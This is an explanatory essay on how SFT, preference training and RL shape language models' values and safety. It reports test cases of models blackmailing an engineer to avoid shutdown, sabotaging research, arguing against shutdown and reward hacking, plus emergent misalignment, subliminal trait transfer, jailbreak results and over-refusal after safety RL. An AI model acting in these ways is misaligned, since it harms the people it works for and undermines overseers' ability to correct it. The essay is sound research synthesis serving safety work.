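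| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift at this stage as minimal to none. That fits most of the table but seems too strong for climate change, where SimPO's 0.27 isn't far below the largest shifts from SFT. DPO also had a larger effect than its column suggests, because it reduced the probability of neutral answers by 0.10 to 0.13 on all three topics and shifted some of that probability to opposition.

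The researchers suspected that the preference data gave the algorithms little to learn from. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers differed in length, tone or style but took much the same position. To test this, they had a larger Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected.

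With this wider gap, DPO raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's support for immigration by 0.53 when support was preferred. When opposition was preferred, the model moved towards it but did not adopt it as its main position. SimPO raised support by only 0.15, and PPO changed little in either direction.

PPO is the only one of the three methods in which the model learns from scores on its own answers. Bhatia and colleagues think the KL penalty is a more likely explanation for PPO's result than an inability of RL to change values, and a smaller penalty did allow larger shifts. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with its factor of e^(r/β), supports their explanation. If supportive answers start out nine times as likely as opposing ones, the reward for opposing answers has to be higher by β · ln 9, or about 2.2β, to make the two equally likely. With β at 0.1, a difference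 of 0.22 would be enough in theory. How firmly PPO holds a model to its SFT values therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which developers choose, relative to the gap in reward.

### A preference stage that did change values

Ordinary preference data can change a model's values. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracked Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from the non-profit institute Ai2, through every stage of its training. The test used 43,960 questions, each of which made the model favour one of two values from a list of 265. These choices gave a ranking of the model's values at each stage, much as match results give a ranking of chess players.

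The ranking of values changed most in the main SFT stage and in DPO. It changed less in an earlier round of SFT on reasoning, and least in RL. Safety-related values rose during SFT, which included datasets made to raise them, then fell during DPO, and they ranked low in the finished model. Sun, Conmy and Engels report the same rise and fall.

Much of this movement may come from a single change in how often the model refuses requests. In many models, the values that rank high are the ones a refusal expresses, so a model that starts refusing less will appear to change dozens of values at once. The shift is still a real change in safety behaviour, and it came from preference data Ai2 curated.

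RL probably changed so little because every reward in Olmo's RL stage was verifiable. A check on the answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on the model's views about privacy or luxury. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* likewise reports that RL with verifiable rewards maintains a model's safety guardrails. By contrast, Ren and colleagues found that models complied with harmful requests more often after SFT on mathematics solutions.

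### Safety training in one stage or both

In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI examined what SFT and RL each contribute when the rewards directly target safety. It trained its o-series reasoning models to recall its safety policies and reason about them before answering. It started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, gave it the relevant policy with each prompt, and used a judge model to filter the resulting reasoning and answers. It then ran SFT on the filtered examples with the policy text removed from the prompts, so that the model had to learn the policy itself. Finally, it ran RL with rewards from the same judge, which could read the policies.

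OpenAI also ran an ablation, an experiment that leaves out parts of a method to see what each contributes. It applied safety training in SFT only, RL only, or both. In the accompanying paper, OpenAI concludes that SFT gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason safely and that RL refines this reasoning.

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), showed a drawback of relying on RL. When safety examples were left out of SFT and safety rewards were kept in RL, the model did well on safety but refused more harmless requests than one trained with both.

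Later ablations by other groups also mostly show that each stage can make a model safer and that combining them works best. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) tested models that handle images against three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around safety training). The base model answered safely 43.9% of the time on average. RL alone raised this to 81.6% and SFT alone to 90.2%. Against one jailbreak, RL alone reached only 59.5%, SFT alone 90.5%, and both together 97.0%. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) also found that RL alone was not enough, with a safety gap of more than 10 percent at three model sizes.

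Low coverage may explain why RL alone falls short, since a model without safety SFT may rarely write a safe answer to a clever attack. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) found that only 24% of Qwen3 8B's rollouts on harmful prompts were safe. Adding safe reference answers to training raised that share to 50% and cut the average rate of safety errors from 5.2% to 2.4%.

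*Beyond SFT* (2025), however, reports higher safety scores for reasoning models after RL than after SFT. Which method does better probably depends on the quality of the examples, the reward and the starting model, all of which vary between these studies.

OpenAI has since put more of its safety training into the reward. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how GPT-5 learned to give as much help as the safety policy allows, whereas earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse. They trained two otherwise identical models, one with the old safety training and one with the new, and compared their answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The new training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. On malicious prompts, it kept safety about the same and raised the helpfulness of the safe answers by more than one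 point on a four-point scale.

Yuan and colleagues say that the main change was in RL, but they also rewrote the SFT examples to teach the new kinds of answer, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the reward. The comparison still shows that a model's safety behaviour can change a lot when only the safety training changes.

### Why RL might leave a trait alone

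A short calculation shows how RL could have little effect on a trait that it is perfectly able to change. Suppose that a share p of a model's answers shows the trait. Those answers earn an average reward of a, and the others earn an average of b. The overall average is p·a + (1 − p)·b, so answers with the trait have an average advantage of (1 − p)(a − b). Under the replicator equation described earlier, p then changes at the rate

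p · (1 − p) · (a − b).

This rate is zero when a equals b, that is, when the average reward is the same with or without the trait. Olmo's verifiable rewards probably come close to this for most values, as does ordinary preference data in which both answers take the same position.

The rate is also small when p is close to 0 or 1, however large the difference in reward. If a model answers harmful prompts unsafely half the time and safe answers get 0.5 more reward, the unsafe share falls at a rate of 0.125. If SFT has already cut the unsafe share to 2%, the rate is about 0.01. RL then appears to have almost no effect, but the same RL might have produced most of the reduction in unsafe answers if it had come first.

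Plain policy gradients can move a trait even when the rewards a and b are equal, as they did when RL selected Alice over Bob. Equal rewards therefore mean only that developers haven't set rewards that favour moving the trait in a particular direction.

Google DeepMind's update doesn't describe what Gemini's RL rewarded, so any of these explanations could account for the similar scores. One reader suggested that the company's safety RL may just be ineffective, or that the dilemmas might miss the properties that RL does affect. In either case, the finding would still be useful to Google because it shows where Gemini's current behaviour comes from, but it would be a poor basis for predicting what happens when a developer deliberately rewards a trait.

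### Supervised data that already contains RL

An SFT-only model's behaviour can also come from RL done on another model. The follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, describes Gemini's SFT data as containing rollouts, so at least some of the text came from models. It lists three "hereditary traits" that SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing rollouts with undesirable properties worked surprisingly poorly. If the models that wrote the rollouts had been through RL, their text could pass on tendencies that RL had created to the SFT-only models.

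The same problem is more visible in OpenAI's method. The judge that supplied the RL rewards had already filtered the SFT examples. Qin and Springenberg showed that SFT on filtered answers raises a lower bound on the RL objective, so the model that received safety training only in SFT had already learned part of what the reward could teach. Its score fairly measures the SFT stage, but not how well a model can do without a reward.

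Pretraining also makes it harder to tell which stage sets a model's values, because developers build reward models from pretrained language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied 10 leading open-weight reward models and found that their values differed according to the language model they were built from. When RL against such a reward model changes a policy's values, part of the change may come from the reward model's own pretraining. Some behaviour from pretraining also survives every later stage. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the unsafe answers that remain after deliberative alignment back to the base model.

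### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test these explanations by varying the SFT data and the RL reward independently. They would start every run from the same pretrained model and prepare two SFT datasets with the same prompts. The same teacher model would write the answers for both, one set before any RL and the other after RL. Researchers should not use the RL reward to filter either dataset.

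After SFT on each dataset, one copy of the model would get no RL, a second would get the developer's usual RL, and a third would get RL with an added reward for the opposite of the trait. That makes six models. For a trait such as flattery, the comparisons would work as follows:

| Comparison | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No RL and usual RL | Equal flattery | The usual RL has no net effect on the trait |
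| Usual RL and reversed reward | Flattery changes only with the reversed reward | RL can move the trait, but the usual reward doesn't |
| Usual RL and reversed reward | Equal flattery | RL can't easily move the trait from this starting point |
| The two SFT datasets, both without RL | More flattery with the RL-trained teacher | The SFT data carries RL's influence |

Researchers would need to run the same tests on the pretrained model to show how much of the trait was there before SFT. The prompts should include some on which the model shows the trait about half the time after SFT, because RL has the most room to change how often the trait appears on those prompts. Researchers would also have to repeat the third kind of run with a weaker KL penalty before concluding that RL can't change a trait, since the penalty alone may have kept the values from changing when Bhatia and colleagues used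 PPO.

Their dataset with the wider gap comes closest so far to the reversed reward. With it, DPO shifted a value that ordinary preference data had left nearly unchanged, though DPO trains on pairs of answers that another model wrote.

People outside a laboratory can't run this experiment on a closed model, and guessing how a model was trained from its behaviour is unreliable. Two readers of Google DeepMind's update brought up Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released in Bing in 2023. One believed its training was mainly RL for following instructions and refusing requests. The other cited speculation that Sydney behaved as it did because it had received only SFT.

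Olmo is a better subject because its data and checkpoints from every stage are public. Ai2 quotes Leon Bergen, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, who says that his team could change one component of the pipeline and measure the effect against the official checkpoints. Olmo's RL stage uses only verifiable rewards, so researchers would have to add a reward for the trait they want to study.

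## Changing behaviour by adding, removing or replacing training examples

Pretraining and SFT together seem to determine most of Gemini's safety behaviour, so the obvious way to change it is to edit the SFT data. Developers can delete examples of bad behaviour, replace them, or add examples of good behaviour. Deletion often works poorly, because a model can pick up a trait from examples that don't visibly show it. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from researchers who deliberately trained models on bad data.

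### Narrow data with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer simple coding tasks with intentionally insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to prompts unrelated to code. It expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah recount in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad behaviour.

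A control in the insecure-code experiment kept nearly the same code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone can't explain it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats this control as the defining part of the experiment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect under many other conditions, including RL on reasoning models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect also appears across model families and sizes, even when researchers train only a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

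The measured rates are less reliable. The same paper cites evidence that they change substantially when the same outputs are scored with a different judge or threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few aligned examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but differences in answer length explained most of this effect. When answer lengths were equalised, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

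### What an answer implies about the assistant

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain emergent misalignment with the persona selection model. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose answers the user reads. They predict that training on an answer to a prompt makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that prompt that way.

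Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how this could work. Write M for a malicious persona and H for a helpful one. After training on a set of examples,

odds of M over H = starting odds × the product, over all examples, of P(y | x, M) / P(y | x, H).

Suppose persona M starts out 1,000 times less likely than persona H. M puts a security hole in half of its programs, while H does so by accident in 5%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of M by 10, so three of them make the two personas equally likely. If the prompt asks for insecure code for a security course, both personas would supply it, so their answers barely change the odds. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, so these numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect.

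Developers can use the same reasoning to make bad data less harmful. In inoculation prompting, they add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. Marks and colleagues report that models trained this way on insecure code do not become broadly misaligned. However, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which such models appeared aligned on general tests but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the training data. Diluting the bad data and training on harmless examples afterwards had the same limitation.

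Studies of models' internals support part of the persona account. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that strengthens misalignment when turned up and suppresses it when turned down. The feature activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of persona directions in the activations during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding those directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

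Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. This fits the persona account if a villainous answer to a user is much stronger evidence about the Assistant's character than a story about a villain.

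Still, these studies don't show that selecting a persona is all that happens. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that some features also weaken in misaligned models, and that strengthening them can realign the models. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues demonstrated in 2025, is a rival explanation in which the meaning of the training text doesn't matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a version in which researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They remove the instruction and fine-tune a student model on the numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives answers such as "Purrfect!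 Cats, of course!"

In the standard procedure, researchers also discard any output that might be related to the trait before training the student (*Mechanist*, 2026). The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Let the student have parameters θ, and let the teacher be the same model after a small change Δ that gave it the trait. On unrelated prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The part of that step along Δ is proportional to

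Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any prompts therefore tends to move the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and the trait may come along. If the student starts from a different base model, the argument no longer applies. Nor does it directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from an instruction.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism in real language models. Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer depends on a few "divergence tokens", the points where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Ignoring these tokens in training mostly removes the effect, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* instead attributes the effect to the use of LoRA add-ons, as its title indicates.

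If a trait can transfer this way, checking the text for it won't help much. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested this with a teacher that preferred destructive actions such as deleting files. After a keyword filter, a language model checked the remaining 1,200 rollouts and removed one. The unsafe preference appeared in 41.8% of the student's trials with this extra check and 35.5% without it. The difference is probably noise, since results varied greatly between training runs, but there is no sign that the extra check helped.

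A student can pick up a teacher's trait without training on text the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden preference scored the student's outputs, and the student acquired the preference by training only on those outputs. Transfer was not detectable when the judge and student came from different models.

### Swapping answers between Gemini and Olmo

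Subliminal learning and persona selection were both among the seven hypotheses that Google DeepMind considered in its June 2026 study of why filtering fails. The team measured the three hereditary traits from the last section in these ways:

- For negative emotion, it told the model repeatedly that it was wrong, and a judge rated the intensity of the model's emotion from 0 to 10.
- For date confusion, it asked the model to summarise 800 documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model doubted that it was really 2026.
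- For blackmail, it used a modified version of a contrived test in which an AI agent has the opportunity to blackmail someone.

Olmo 3 shows none of these traits after its own SFT. Its pipeline differs from Gemini 3 Flash's in the pretrained model, the SFT prompts and the SFT answers, so the team swapped these parts to find out which mattered.

One team paired 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data with four sets of answers. One set was Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the other three. The team then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

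The model still blackmailed and doubted the date when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did neither when trained on the original Olmo answers. The pretrained model and the prompts were the same in both cases, so the answers must be the main cause of these two traits. Kimi's and GLM's answers had similar effects to Olmo's. Negative emotion, however, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and who wrote the answers made little difference.

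The team next looked for the answers responsible. They selected 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and tried different combinations of answers.

| The 734 date prompts | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost unchanged |
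| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | No |

The team found the same pattern for blackmail, using 540 prompts on which either model's answer involved roleplay. Replacing Gemini's answers on 5% to 7% of the prompts thus removed a trait that remained when the team deleted those prompts instead.

The finished Olmo model almost never recognises the opportunity to blackmail, so it may avoid blackmail only because it isn't capable enough. But lack of ability doesn't explain the result for Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's answers. That model recognised the opportunity only slightly less often than the other models did, and was the least likely to blackmail in the cases where it did recognise the opportunity.

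### Why deletion did so little

Deleting the date prompts removes the most direct examples of date confusion, but it doesn't show the model any other way to treat dates. When the model later gets a document from 2026, its behaviour depends on what it learned from the other 9,266 Gemini answers. Replacing the answers to the date prompts gives the model examples of a different behaviour. Google DeepMind points out that replacing an answer changes the model more than removing one.

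The earlier formula shows how a trait could survive the deletion of some examples if many of the remaining ones each carry a faint hint of it. Suppose each Gemini answer is 0.1% more likely to come from an assistant that doubts the date than from one that doesn't. Then 10,000 answers multiply the odds that the assistant doubts the date by 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000. Without the 734 date prompts, the factor is still about 10,500. A judge checking one answer at a time couldn't detect such a faint hint.

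This can't be the full explanation, because it predicts an abrupt switch from one persona to the other as Gemini's share of the answers grows. When Google DeepMind mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. The formula also doesn't explain why replacing 7% of the answers was enough to remove the trait, unless the answers about dates count for far more than the rest.

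Fewer Gemini answers were enough to shift the student's blackmail rate, and almost every change the team tried affected it. The rate rose even when the team used Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total. The team thinks that Gemini often blackmails because it tends to roleplay, and that the student picks up this tendency. A filter that looks for blackmail would miss ordinary roleplay.

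The table shows how the results bear on the seven hypotheses.

| Possible reason that filtering fails | What the swaps suggest |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait get past the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Less likely, because teacher and student started from different parameters |
| SFT evokes a Gemini persona that the model learned in pretraining | Less likely in its simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
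| The remaining answers still fit an assistant with the trait | Still possible |
| The SFT prompts don't cover the situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Not the main cause of date confusion or blackmail, but possible for negative emotion |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers are | Not the main cause of date confusion or blackmail, but possible for negative emotion |
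| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the SFT data | Wrong for date confusion and blackmail |

Different starting parameters in teacher and student don't rule out every form of subliminal learning. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Draganov and colleagues (2026) that a teacher with a prompted trait can pass it to models from other families, and that filtering by meaning doesn't stop this. Stronger evidence against subliminal learning is that the students didn't simply copy their teachers. They doubted the date less than their teachers did but blackmailed more.

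Nobody has identified which of the remaining examples restore a trait after the examples that clearly show it are deleted. Some remaining examples might still show the trait mildly, or the model might infer it from an overall impression of the assistant. Both would have similar effects, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. It is also unclear whether negative emotion comes from gaps in Gemini's SFT prompts, from frustrated answers to some of those prompts, or from both.

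Developers may have more success looking for a trait inside the model than in the text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after narrow fine-tuning. An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only question the model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) added bad examples to SFT and DPO data and compared several remedies. For broad traits, removing the offending tokens was less reliable than inoculation prompting, adjusting activations during training or changing the reward.

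### Examples that give reasons

Adding examples can work much better than removing them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced blackmail and similar behaviour in its Claude models. In the best-known test, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In two related tests, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

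Anthropic first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the model did nothing wrong, but this helped surprisingly little. For the next dataset, Anthropic sampled answers with extra instructions about honesty, human oversight or uncertainty, then removed the instructions before training. The model still did nothing wrong in these answers, but it more often discussed its values and explained its choice.

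The most efficient dataset, "difficult advice", was quite different from the tests. In it, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model has no tools and isn't under threat. The table shows average rates of misaligned behaviour across the three tests.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
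| Similar scenarios, good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

All of these answers were written with extended thinking turned off, so the reasons were in the text the user would read. For the difficult advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra data. Skipping a similar revision of the prompts raised the rate only to 2%.

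The comparison between conduct and reasons isn't perfectly controlled, because the extra instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran a simpler test in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a small Qwen model to put the final answers to mathematics problems in a box, then checked whether it also boxed answers to other questions. With examples alone, it boxed those answers 10.3% of the time. When each training answer also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the rate was 94.5%.

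But adding an irrelevant sentence saying that the question was part of a larger set also raised the rate to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy can't explain this. The content of the reason clearly helps, but some of the improvement may come from adding any text that is the same on every example. Reasons can also strengthen bad traits. The same researchers trained a model to argue against being shut down, and it did so most strongly when the training answers explained why its continued operation mattered.

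The persona account could explain why reasons help. Many kinds of character might decline to blackmail an engineer, including one that didn't notice the opportunity. A character that notices it and explains why blackmail would be wrong will probably behave well in other situations too. Anthropic also found that good answers reduced misalignment more when the training prompt told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This is the reverse of inoculation prompting, since good behaviour is stronger evidence of good character when it goes against instructions than when it follows them.

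Good scores on a test can be misleading if the training data resembles the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios similar to the test, almost never blackmailed in it, but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Training on difficult advice gave the best overall score in a broader automated assessment.

### Documents and stories about the assistant

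Developers can also add training documents that describe good behaviour, rather than chats that demonstrate it. Anthropic generated blog posts, papers, podcast transcripts and other documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. It trained a base model on these before training it on chat data. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of this material targeted the blackmail scenario.

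Kutasov and colleagues think Claude blackmailed because its safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools, so in a dramatic scenario with tools, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Documents also taught the model facts about the constitution better than chats with the same content. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* tried a similar approach on Gemini 3 Flash, but the first models could list the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

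The team eventually improved the model's results on most of its safety tests by training on documents, and on all of them by training on chats in which Gemini gave difficult advice. The tests were deliberately different from the training data. In one, the model acted as a therapist while another model played a client with escalating delusions. In others, it worked as an agent with tools. Adding the new data caused no significant loss of ability.

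### Whether the gains last

Anthropic tested whether better SFT data still matters after RL. It trained four versions of a Claude Haiku-sized model. One was trained only on generic chat and agent data. The other three were also trained on documents about the constitution, and two of those on higher-quality chats as well. All four then went through RL that rewarded harmless behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the versions that were better aligned before RL stayed better aligned throughout it.

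This is a fairly easy test, because the RL rewarded the behaviour that the data was meant to teach. RL that rewards only mathematics or programming is a harder test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose to behave well, and another on documents in which they choose to behave badly. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then went through SFT and RL on reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

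On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the model trained on good examples scored best and the one trained on bad examples scored worst. In chats, these two models usually scored about the same, and at least as well as the model trained without the documents. In tests with agents, the three models showed no consistent difference. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model.

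The two results don't directly conflict, since Anthropic and OpenAI used different documents as well as different rewards. But they mean developers can't assume that the benefits of added data will survive RL aimed at other abilities.

Later SFT can also erase a trait. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to avoid harmful actions when acting as an agent. They trained both further on ordinary instructions answered by the original Qwen model. The version previously trained only on chats lost up to 88% of its improvement, while the version first trained on documents lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact difference is uncertain.

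Even lasting gains may not cover every kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, in which Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. Yet *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models from that year sabotaging code and assisting fraud in other scenarios.

### Side effects of added examples

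New examples can teach habits that developers didn't intend, even if each example looks fine. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so it wrote many examples of the model doing so. The model began to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". Every request in the examples was unclear, so the model could fit them equally well by always asking.

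The team now has a language model scan batches of examples for recurring patterns, then counts how often each pattern occurs in the full dataset. In one dataset, many answers opened by validating the user's feelings. The team suspected that training on these answers made the model more likely to accept a client's delusions. Removing them reduced such openings from 26% to 20% of the model's answers, but the model accepted delusions about as often as before, so the pattern wasn't causing the problem.

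Added data can also damage abilities when another model writes it. De la Fuente and Conmy found that training a Qwen model on answers written by Claude lowered its score on graduate-level science questions. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated prompts recovered most of the loss and kept the desired behaviour. This agrees with the earlier finding that training a model on its own text causes less forgetting. Adding Qwen's answers only after the other training restored its ability but weakened the new behaviour. Google DeepMind likewise had better results when it mixed the new examples with its usual SFT data than when it trained on the new examples separately afterwards.

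## Rewarding chosen traits with reinforcement learning

Developers can also shape a model's traits by rewarding them directly. Google DeepMind found that SFT sets most of Gemini's safety behaviour, but RL creates no pressure towards a trait unless answers that show it receive higher rewards than answers that don't. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested such rewards in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced a small part of an ordinary RL run with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. The resulting model did better on most of 53 tests unrelated to those conversations.

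### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

The study started from the idea that good behaviour comes from a few general tendencies. If so, a model that does well on one safety test should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 tests and found an average rank correlation of 0.107 between pairs of tests, which is weak but clearly higher than when they shuffled the scores. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in the shuffled data. The models seem to share some general tendency, but most of the variation comes from something else.

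The researchers used all 15 chosen traits in training, then measured seven of them directly on new conversations. The table shows scores from 0 to 1.

| Trait | What the model should do | After ordinary RL | After RL with trait rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Claim as much as the evidence supports and no more | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Metacognitive transparency | Show its assumptions, doubts and corrections | 0.32 | 0.47 |
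| Corrigibility | Accept correction or shutdown and preserve oversight | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Downside-aware planning | Spot hazards early and prefer reversible steps | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protect the weaker party's safety and choices | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Favour open criteria over prestige or dominance | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Universalizable fairness | Use standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places | 0.53 | 0.76 |

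Some of the other eight traits concern usefulness more than safety, such as fitting a lot of practical value into a short answer and reading the user's real situation correctly. OpenAI says the list is a starting point for experiments, not an answer to which values AI should have.

A language model wrote each conversation from a description of a trait and a description of one of 12 domains: health, education, science, mathematics, law, business, engineering, national security, games, creative writing, art and music, and AI research. The researchers steered it towards hard cases in which neither a generically helpful response nor a flat refusal would be a good answer.

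In one engineering example, a director wants the status lights on a fleet of 620 robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes. Changing the brightness requires a firmware update, and most of the robots are busy. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the answer. To score well on this one, the model has to choose the lowest-risk plan that works, limit any update to a few robots on their chargers, say when to stop and reverse the update, and state the remaining risk.

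### Replacing 5% of the data

Jagadeesh and colleagues started two RL runs from the same model and gave them equal compute. The baseline run used a standard mixture of RL data. In the other, trait conversations replaced 5% of that mixture.

They then tested both models on 53 evaluations of deception, reward hacking, scheming, safety and health advice, which many researchers had built independently of the trait data. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them and gained an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

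To check whether the trait-trained model had simply become better at recognising tests, the researchers looked separately at the 16 evaluations based on data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model did better on 14 of these, so the improvement does extend to realistic prompts. But the average gain was only 3.6 points, compared with an implied gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations. The gain may be smaller because the model recognised the artificial tests, or because the baseline already behaved well on ordinary prompts, leaving less to improve.

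### Training in one domain and testing in others

Training and testing in the main run may have overlapped more than they seem to, because one of the 12 domains was AI research, including oversight and safety mechanisms, which is close to the subject of several tests. Two further runs restricted the domains.

In the first, Jagadeesh and colleagues left out all health and science conversations. The model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, including some that use rubrics written by physicians.

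In the second experiment, all of the trait conversations were about health. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with 14 significant gains, one significant loss and an average gain of 11.3 points. The largest improvement the paper details was on impossible coding tasks, which test whether a model will cheat. The score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The score for avoiding deception in the model's reasoning rose from 0.60 to 0.66. The paper's abstract also lists general misalignment among the improvements, but the rise on that test, from 0.84 to 0.88, was not significant.

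This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, and the persona account could explain both. An assistant that admits what it doesn't know about a medicine probably also won't fake a test result. However, the training was narrow only in its subject. Truthfulness about medicines and truthfulness about code may be much the same habit. The researchers accept that many of their tests may share underlying features with the traits they rewarded, and they treat this overlap as part of their hypothesis as well as a caveat.

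### The same conversations with a different reward

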